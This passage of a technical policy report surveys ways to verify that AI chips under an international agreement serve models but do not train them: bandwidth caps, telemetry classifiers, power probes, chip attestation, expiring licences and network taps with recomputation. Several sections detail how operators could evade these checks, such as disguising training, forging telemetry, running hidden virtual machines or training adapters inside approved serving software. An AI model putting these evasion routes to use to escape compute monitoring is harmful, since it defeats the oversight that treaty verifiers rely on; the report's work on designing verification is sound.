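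American officials soon decided that the link limit was not working. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes the Commerce Department's view that the scaled-down chips Nvidia sold to China offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The department replaced its criteria for chips in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), and link speed no longer determined whether the rules covered a chip.

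The H800 shows that engineers can adapt to a moderate reduction in link speed, but it is not evidence against a cap of 1 megabyte per second, because the 2022 threshold was 600,000 times higher. The rules also restricted the wrong links for separating training from inference. They slowed the connections between nearby chips, which inference also needs when it splits a model across several chips, and did not limit the network between servers. A cap at the edge of a pod limits traffic leaving the pod and does not slow the connections between chips inside it.

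### Loading models, longer runs and work inside a pod

An operator has to load a model before running it, and a tight bandwidth cap makes loading very slow. Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 125 kilobytes per second. DeepSeek-V3's compressed weights would take almost eight days at 1 megabyte per second, though only an hour and a half at Lucid's cap.

Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch a pod to high speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. The verifier would then need to know what data crossed the link during that time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the weights belong to a permitted model before passing them on. Traffic during loading also flows mainly into the pod, whereas training sends large updates both ways.

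An operator can also accept the slowdown and train for longer. A hundredfold slowdown would turn a three-month frontier run into a 25-year one, which no developer would attempt. But 100,000 H100s can normally train DeepSeek-V3 in about a day, and the same slowdown would stretch that to a little over three months. The protection a cap gives therefore depends on the size of the fleet and of the model that the agreement is meant to prevent. A secret three-month run would take the chips away from serving users, which others might notice.

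A cap doesn't prevent research on small models, because they fit inside a pod. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assume, 128 H100s could train a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens in about 33 hours. A large data centre has room for hundreds of such experiments at once, and some could test training methods that need less communication. An agreement that relies on caps would therefore also need a ban on that research, or a way to check what runs inside the pods. Devices that read the content of recorded traffic could help, as could regular memory wipes.

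Fine-tuning is difficult to stop for similar reasons. Pods that use LoRA exchange only about 84 megabytes for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full gradient. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning, and they warn that a cap may be ineffective against both. Reinforcement learning is the more serious problem for frontier models, because generating rollouts is inference and produces no more traffic than serving users.

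## Recognising training from power, memory and usage readings

A verifier can use telemetry to learn something about the work inside a pod, which a cap on traffic does not reveal. Telemetry consists of readings of how much power the chips draw, how full their memory is and how busy they are. It contains no code, weights or users' data, and operators already collect much of it to keep their machines running.

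### What cloud providers already know

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies that rent out compute could tell a regulator about their customers. Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, which puts an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations, or about 10²⁴ if the chips reach 40% of their peak speed. Under the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a provider could ignore every customer who rents much less chip time than this, unless the customer also rents elsewhere.

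Billing records don't show whether chips were training a model or serving users, but providers already track each cluster's power consumption and internal traffic, and some also record how heavily each chip's cores and memory are used. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet.

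Software can learn to sort workloads from power, memory and usage readings. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest that customers declare what they intend to run. The provider would check the declaration with a classifier and investigate further when the classifier's result is uncertain.

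### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier can detect when a GPU is training a model. They used nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software provides without slowing the chip. These are how busy the cores and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to its host computer.

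Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to the B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and they had disguised it in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. In the other 185, the GPU did something else, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video, or sat idle.

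The classifier works as follows:

1. It cuts the readings into windows of 30 seconds.
2. For each window, it computes 166 statistics, such as the average power draw, how much the power varies and how regularly it rises and falls.
3. A random forest of 400 decision trees estimates the probability that the window comes from training. Each tree puts a series of yes-or-no questions to the statistics, which it has learned from labelled examples.

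On runs it had not learned from, the classifier had an accuracy of 98.2%. It recognised 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and misclassified 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Window length made little difference. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, and no length did better than 99.0%.

A verifier will sometimes have to monitor a chip that its classifier was not trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised workloads. But a classifier trained on a single consumer card often got less than half of the data-centre cases right. The verifier therefore needs examples from a variety of hardware, though not from every model.

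### Why training stands out

Rahman and Tajdari trace their result to the backward pass, which adds about twice the computation of the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. An operator can spread this extra work over time but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

Neither energy use nor the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic identifies training on its own. A busy inference service can use as much energy as training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training setups on an H100, and in 35% of them, including prefill, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was within the range typical of training.

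The more distinctive sign of training is a power draw that rises and falls with each training step. Power is high during the forward and backward passes, when the chip's arithmetic units are busy, then drops while the chips exchange gradients and the optimizer updates the weights. An inference service handles a constantly changing mix of requests and usually has no such cycle. The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend separates training from inference by how the readings change over time, without using absolute levels of power or memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into an H200 ten million times a second and found that the optimizer's update was the clearest sign of training.

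### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them, ending with 20 families of disguises. To test how the classifier would handle a new disguise, they trained it without one family at a time and tested it on that family.

| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Training recognised |
|---|---|
| Four families for machines with several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |
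| Average of the 18 families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Two families designed with full access to an earlier classifier | 43% and 87% |

The result for several GPUs matters most for large models, which don't fit on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari think training across several chips is harder to hide because the operator also has to disguise the traffic between them. But some results were below the averages, and one single-GPU family that needed no access to the classifier was recognised only 59% of the time.

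Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. Before that, an operator who had studied the classifier could escape it up to 94% of the time. A verifier can't count on getting examples of another government's best disguise, so the results for unseen disguises are a better guide to how a treaty would work. The verifier should also assume that a capable intelligence service might steal its classifier.

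Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured four disguises of their own, which cut training speed by 28 to 69%. An operator with plenty of chips might accept that for a small run, but a frontier run could need up to three times as many chips.

### Rare training and false alarms

When training is rare, most of the classifier's alarms are false. Suppose 1% of 100,000 windows come from training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier flags 989 of the 1,000 training windows and 3,029 of the other 99,000, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs produces 28.8 million half-minute windows a day, so an operator who never trained anything would set off about 880,000 false alarms daily.

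The verifier could wait to act until the classifier flags three windows in a row. If the classifier's errors were independent, this would happen in 97% of three-window sequences of training and only 0.003% of sequences of other work. With 1,000 sequences of training and 99,000 of other work, there would be 967 correct alarms and about three false ones.

However, the errors probably aren't independent. If an inference service resembles training, the classifier may misclassify it all day, and taking more readings won't correct the mistake. Inspectors then have to find out what the chips were doing, for example by checking the operator's records or rerunning some of the work. Once they know, they can add the case to the examples used to train the classifier.

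The classifier gives a probability, so the verifier can also choose how much evidence to require before raising an alarm. A cloud provider might set a high threshold to avoid bothering customers, while a government looking for a secret run might accept more false alarms. The choice is easier for large training runs because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A verifier can require strong evidence from many chips at once and still have many chances to detect the run.

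### When the operator controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are real. Improving the classifier cannot ensure this, because the management software runs on the host computer, and whoever controls that computer could report invented numbers or replay readings from a permitted workload.

The problem is more serious when the party being monitored runs the data centre. A cloud customer usually controls only its own programs, so the provider can trust the readings and could use Rahman and Tajdari's method today. A country that owns its data centre controls everything the readings pass through, so the method would need hardware that signs its readings and proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

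Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals that a verifier could use even if it trusts neither the GPU nor its host. Their approach is to give the GPU a task and time the answer. Three of their tests use puzzles that take a known amount of computation, and a GPU that is busy with something else answers late. The fourth test checks memory:

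1. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data. In the main experiment, this was 60 gigabytes on an H100.
2. At unpredictable times, it sends a new random number, and the GPU has to combine this with pieces of data from all over that memory.
3. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU takes longer to answer. The difference in the experiment was more than 350 milliseconds, far too large to miss.

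These tests measure how busy a GPU is or whether its memory is occupied, not whether it is training. In the experiment, a 72-billion-parameter language model pushed some of the test data out of memory while doing only inference. The tests are therefore more useful for confirming that chips declared idle are idle. Running the puzzles continuously uses power and slows legitimate work. The memory test barely affects speed, but it takes up space that KV caches could use. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates.

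### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier can measure electricity with its own equipment instead of relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing the classifier on each one without having trained it on examples of that disguise. It recognised training at least 99% of the time with three of them. With the fourth, the rate varied from 48 to 88%, but adding a rule to detect the brief power dip during the optimizer's update raised it to at least 98%.

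A probe like this could also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's supply current while it ran prefill, ran decode or sat idle, then set an alarm for readings that looked different. Although the alarm was built without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised ones. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time.

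An alarm from Kimpson's check means only that the work is undeclared. Ordinary scientific computation would set it off as well as training. The check therefore suits a rule that lists permitted workloads, but inspectors need a recording of every workload on the list. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the check flagged all of it. With recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nothing else runs while they record, because a recording that includes training can make the check miss later training without any sign that it has failed. A service that runs many models under varying demand would need far more recordings than the one small model in this experiment.

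Fitting a probe to every GPU would be a huge job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter on a whole facility's power supply. Their software looks for the rhythm of training, which in their model repeats about once a second, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

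The strongest disguises in this simulation hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Combining a full day of windows still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs, with false alarms in about 0.1% of genuine inference runs. In a small experiment, the disguise that worked best over a full day also needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Some inference, such as processing large batches of documents overnight, also has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm. The results come entirely from synthetic data, so they need testing in a real data centre.

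Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from A100s to calculate how much hidden computation a verifier could not rule out from total energy use. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a shorter, faster format. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and restrict how the chips operated, the figure fell to 0.059.

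That limits how much power meters can help with cumulative counting. Assuming H100s behave like A100s, even with the best figure, 0.059, a verifier monitoring 100,000 H100s could not rule out 5.8 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Power readings can help to recognise training, but cumulative counting needs other measurements too.

### From a few GPUs to a data centre

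None of the experiments on real hardware came close to the scale of frontier training. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and both current-probe experiments used only one. All of them used Nvidia chips, so Google's TPUs and Huawei's accelerators remain untested. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test inference services with many simultaneous users. These would be the main workload in an inference-only data centre, so the false-positive rate there could be quite different from 3.06%.

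Their undisguised training runs were supervised training (learning from fixed examples) on one or more GPUs, including runs that divided a model between GPUs, and LoRA fine-tuning. They list no reinforcement learning, and neither do the two current-probe experiments. This is a serious gap, because chips that generate rollouts (the model outputs used in reinforcement learning) should give readings much like those from chips that serve users. If the operator updates the weights on separate chips, the verifier might recognise training only on those chips.

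Better data would help with some of these problems. AI companies have large clusters but little reason to publish what each chip was doing, while independent researchers can label their workloads but have few chips. Some researchers therefore want publicly funded clusters to publish their telemetry with a description of each workload. One candidate is Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and was used to train Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Publishing telemetry would give researchers recordings of real training on thousands of chips, and they could later use the same clusters to test electrical current probes and facility meters. It would not verify compliance with a treaty, because the operators who volunteered would probably be the ones nobody suspects.

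## Attestation by the chip

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what software it is running. A verifier can then check that the chip has loaded an approved program for serving a model, rather than guess from the chip's behaviour whether it is training. The data centre's operator can't easily forge this signature, although they could make up power and memory readings.

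### From start-up to signed report

Attestation uses two standard tools of cryptography. A hash function turns any file into a short number, called a hash, that works as a digital fingerprint. A digital signature combines a message with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether somebody has altered it since. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how these tools work together:

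1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in each chip at the factory and certifies it. This key vouches for a second key, which signs the reports.
2. When the machine starts, a small program in permanent memory runs first. It hashes the next piece of software before starting it, and that piece does the same for the one after, up through the firmware and the operating system.
3. The chip adds each hash to a protected register. If the register holds R and the next piece of software is S, the new value is h(R, h(S)), where h is the hash function. Later software can add to this record but can't erase what came before.
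4. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the register's value and the version of its own firmware. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the register's value with an approved list.

### Trusted execution environments

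Somebody with full control of a machine could tamper with the software after it has loaded. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that makes this much harder. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory and keeps out other programs, including the hypervisor, which divides a server into virtual machines. The operator can still see when the environment uses memory, but can't read the contents. Running software in a TEE is called confidential computing. Current AMD and Intel processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, so developers don't have to rewrite their programs.

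For AI, the protection also has to cover the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Nvidia's H100 can decrypt data internally, encrypt its results and sign its own report. An accelerator without these features can be attached to the main processor's protected environment. The paper does not cover the links between accelerators, although large models have to run on several accelerators at once. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those links.

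Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out machines protected by confidential computing. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on such machines, and a user's device checks the software before it sends a prompt. A model's owner can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine whose report matches the software the owner expects. Under an inference-only agreement, a provider could therefore run its model in the recipient's data centre without handing over the weights.

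Nobody yet sells attestation that covers an entire data centre. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes today's tools as a patchwork and argues that governments can't mandate them, or make agreements about them, without precise standards.

### An approved program on a shared cluster

Suppose ministries, companies and a university share a cluster of 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. An agreement allows them to use it only to serve Llama 3.1 405B. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 of each server's 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The approved list contains hashes of the firmware, the operating system, the serving program with its settings, and the weights.

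When a server starts, its main processor and its eight GPUs send signed reports to the verifier. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record. If everything matches, the verifier can confirm that this server has started this program with these weights. The verifier receives no information about what users ask.

The hash has to cover the program and every setting that could let an operator load adapters or change weights while it runs. Serving programs such as vLLM can load adapters while they run, and developers also use them to generate rollouts, which requires changing the weights regularly. With those features switched on, an operator could train an adapter by MeZO, a method that uses only forward passes, without altering the approved program. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's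 system.

Now suppose that the developers of the serving program fix a security flaw. The fix changes the program's hash, so an updated server would fail the check until the verifier approves the new version:

1. The operator gives the verifier the new source code.
2. The verifier reviews the changes and compiles the code. The result should be identical to the operator's file, but much of today's software doesn't compile to exactly the same file every time.
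3. The verifier adds the new hash to the list.
4. The operator restarts the servers in batches, and the verifier then removes the old hash.

Between the third and fourth steps, the list contains a version with a known flaw, which the operator might be able to use to run its own code inside the approved program. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists, but here that would mean rejecting all 1,000 servers at once. If the verifier instead allowed a week for the change, the cluster's 8,000 H100s would have time to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. At 40% of peak speed, they would need less than four days.

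### What the report leaves open

The university would like to use PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, for its research. Attestation could prove that a server has loaded PyTorch, but PyTorch can both run and train models, depending on the scripts researchers give it later. The verifier could approve each script, but this would be impractical for researchers who change their scripts several times a day. Attestation therefore suits a list of permitted programs with narrow functions. It can't establish that a general-purpose program will never train a model, so the university would need separate servers and other forms of checking.

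A matching report also covers only one virtual machine. The hypervisor could start a second one on the same hardware, with different software, and the first would not detect it. In Gloria Z's example, an operator diverts 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. The hidden work would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days.

The verifier could narrow this gap by adding the hypervisor to the approved list and accepting only a version that blocks unapproved virtual machines from starting. The verifier would then also have to trust a large and complicated program. This approach doesn't cover accelerators that never send a report, so the verifier would still need a complete inventory of accelerators and checks that do not rely on the chip.

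Confidential computing can make other checks harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a protected accelerator switches off its debugging and measurement features because they could leak data, so a verifier may lose some of the telemetry that helps to recognise training.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Attestation depends on security features that the accelerator's manufacturer designed and mostly keeps secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor with a published design that outsiders can audit. In this system, called flexHEG, the "guarantee processor" checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

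In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator, perhaps in place of the network card. It can then inspect and block work without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Auditors would learn whether the work followed the rules without seeing the code or weights.

The rules could be as simple as keeping a log for later audits, or they could involve automatic checks of each workload. Petrie and Aarne work through an example that counts the FLOP of a training run across many accelerators. Cumulative counting needs this figure, and power meters can't supply it. For an inference-only agreement, the processor could accept only approved weights and block outgoing traffic on the scale of a gradient. Changing the rules later would require approval from enough of the parties named in advance.

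Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that somebody has opened it, which deters a country that wants to cheat in secret. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the accelerator when somebody tries to break in. This second kind would also work against a country that openly leaves the agreement and returns its inference chips to training, but a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

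Building these parts into new accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, flexHEG chips would replace older chips in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. An agreement that restricted chip production would delay the replacement, because older chips would stay competitive for longer.

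Adding the parts to existing servers would be faster, and some server trays have spare slots for them. But an attacker could more easily separate such parts from the accelerator, and Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from reading the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2025, an early prototype could measure power from outside, but their plan still listed the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the automatic checks as research projects. Baker and colleagues also list tamper-proof enclosures and carefully vetted open chip designs as unsolved engineering problems.

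### Licences that expire

A simpler mechanism would stop a chip from working unless its operator regularly obtained a new licence. The licence would be a signed message that names the chip and limits the time or the number of operations it covers. Firmware would check the signature and halt the chip once the licence ran out. Two common security features would protect the check. Secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and rollback protection rejects older versions that lack the check.

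Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers may be able to add such licences to existing accelerators through a firmware update, but this remains a proposal. A licence by itself limits only how much a chip computes. To enforce an inference-only rule, the licensing body would have to refuse renewal unless it had evidence of permitted use, such as a complete set of matching attestation reports.

An expiring licence limits how much computation a recipient can do after it breaks the agreement. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s can do about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, so monthly renewal would hold a fleet of that size roughly to the draft agreement's ceiling. A fleet of 100,000 would reach the ceiling in seven hours. With licences that short, every hospital and office using the fleet would depend on several renewals a day, and a network failure could cut off service to all of them.

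### Trust in both directions

Attestation requires the verifier to trust hardware that the recipient holds. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments by physically attacking the hardware. Manufacturers designed these environments mainly to resist malicious software, and data centres rely on cameras and locked cages to keep intruders away from the machines. This arrangement is reasonable for a cloud customer, but not under a treaty, where the suspected attacker owns the data centre. Gloria Z thinks most of the weaknesses can be fixed with years of adversarial testing, open designs and some loss of speed. Petrie and Aarne would rely on the enclosure.

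An enclosure can be useful even if it can be broken into. Each chip has its own key, so a government that wanted thousands of chips to send false reports would have to open thousands of enclosures. If it opened 1,000 out of 10,000, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding no opened enclosures. If it opened 100, they would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. This assumes that opening an enclosure always leaves a mark that inspectors can recognise.

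The manufacturer's keys are a bigger risk, because anyone who holds them can certify a fake chip and sign any report with it. In a deal between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors checking American data centres would rely on certificates from an American company, which the US government might compel to certify fake chips. Gloria Z concludes that depending only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

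The recipient also has reason to distrust the supplier, which may be able to spy on the chips or switch them off if it can send firmware updates or withhold licences. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia replied the next month that its chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. That position conflicts with proposals for expiring licences, since a chip that stops working when a foreign body refuses to renew its licence effectively has a kill switch.

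Technical measures can reduce this distrust. Each side could add its own key, so that a valid report needs both signatures. A chip could also derive its key from tiny random differences in its circuits, so there would be no factory copy to steal. Someone trustworthy would still have to record which key belongs to which chip. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan finished chips and compare them with the published design, but this remains an open research problem. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

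If renewing a chip's licence requires both countries' signatures, either country can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each country can renew its own licences, so expiry dates would not limit either country's use of its chips. A neutral body with the deciding vote would avoid both outcomes, provided the two governments could agree on the body.

### American legislation and the suppliers

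Congress has been working on chip security for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports. It would require checks on where exported AI chips are, but not on what they compute. Earlier that month, Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper licence. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

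The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is fairly loose. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic site audits would count as such a mechanism, so the department could carry out the law without changing any chip. Rehman also objects that the bill does not require surprise inspections, so operators would have time to move smuggled chips.

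The toughest option in the bill locates a chip by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond of the challenge is at most 100 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a country in most cases.

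The chip industry has publicly opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop".

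Nvidia has since moved closer to the position of the bill's supporters. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates GPUs' locations from telemetry and signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect.

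In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export measures into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed to include them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House Republicans had published the bill's text by 9 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes the bill's limits on chip exports to China but does not mention location checks, so it is unclear whether the text includes the Act.

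## Checking recorded traffic, outputs and memory

A verifier who trusts neither the prover's chips nor their manufacturer can check the work from outside. Devices on the cables record what enters and leaves a group of accelerators, and a separate server later repeats a sample of the recorded work. If the declared model, given the recorded prompt, produces exactly the recorded answer, the record is consistent with ordinary inference. A recorded gradient or set of new weights would fail this check, because an approved inference program can't produce either from a user's prompt.

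### From the cable to a verdict

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out such a check from start to finish. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the recording device. Together, the two designs work as follows:

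1. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, sits on every link between the accelerators and the outside world. It computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The prover keeps the traffic itself and a list of which hashes belong to which request. The verifier already holds the hashes, so the prover can't alter the records later without breaking the match. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
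3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, perhaps months later. The prover has to load the matching traffic, the weights and the code onto a separate server inside its own data centre.
4. The server confirms that the traffic matches the hashes and that the model is on the permitted list. It then runs the declared program on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.
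5. The server tells both sides whether the sample passed, and nothing else.

If the prover can't supply traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A wrong output is harder to interpret, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and cause a mismatch without any cheating. The two governments would therefore need to agree on a procedure for telling faults from violations. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation.

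Internet traffic also has timing, port numbers and other details that recomputation can't predict, and these could carry hidden data. The device overwrites such values with random numbers that both sides help generate, and evens out the timing. A glass splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

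The two sides also have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash. Shorter batches create more hashes to store, but longer ones take longer to check. Cankaya and colleagues point out that checking a single hash of a month's traffic would take a month of recomputation. The records can also be bulky, because chatbots often send each token in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging. A cluster producing 100,000 tokens per second would generate 1.7 terabytes of such traffic a day. The tokens alone would take up about 17 gigabytes, so it would help if the prover could recreate the packaging exactly instead of storing it.

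Taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. But taps there can't record traffic from training that stays inside the building, and can only stop the results from getting out. For inference, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests drawing the boundary around each pod of a few hundred accelerators, so that traffic from training across several pods would have to pass through the taps. Links inside a pod carry far more data than the links leaving it and are much harder to record.

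### How many samples the verifier needs

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks s of them at random. Each check lands on a true record with probability 1 − f, so the verifier finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ˢ. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
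|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a verifier that only wants to limit the share of false records needs no more samples for a country's whole fleet than for one data centre. Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. One H100 could do that in less than three hours at 40% of its peak speed. Three large CPUs could do it in a day, or about 30 CPUs if imitating a GPU's arithmetic makes the work ten times slower.

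Repeated checks make lasting violations very risky. At 300 samples a day, a prover who falsified 0.1% of its records would have a 74% chance of going undetected for a day, but only about a 0.01% chance of going undetected for a month. However, 0.1% of a huge service can still be a lot of work, such as 10 million requests a day for a service that handles 10 billion. The formula assumes that a false record always fails the check, which is true only if the server can repeat honest work exactly.

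### Why the same model can give different answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random. These choices are easy to repeat if the prover records the seed used to generate the random numbers.

Rounding causes more trouble. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The differences are tiny, but occasionally they change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

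Cankaya found that this variation is mostly predictable. When he repeated a run on the same type of Nvidia GPU with the same software and batch size, the results were identical to the last bit. The exceptions were a few models with heavily compressed weights, whose software added partial results in whatever order they happened to arrive. For everything else, the prover would need to record five things:

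- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes while a service runs, and recording it takes one number per forward pass. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced the intermediate results of a model with 4 billion parameters, so the verifier may not need the same chips as the prover. He has not yet extended it to models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most frontier models do. It also doesn't cover training, where order-dependent additions are more common.

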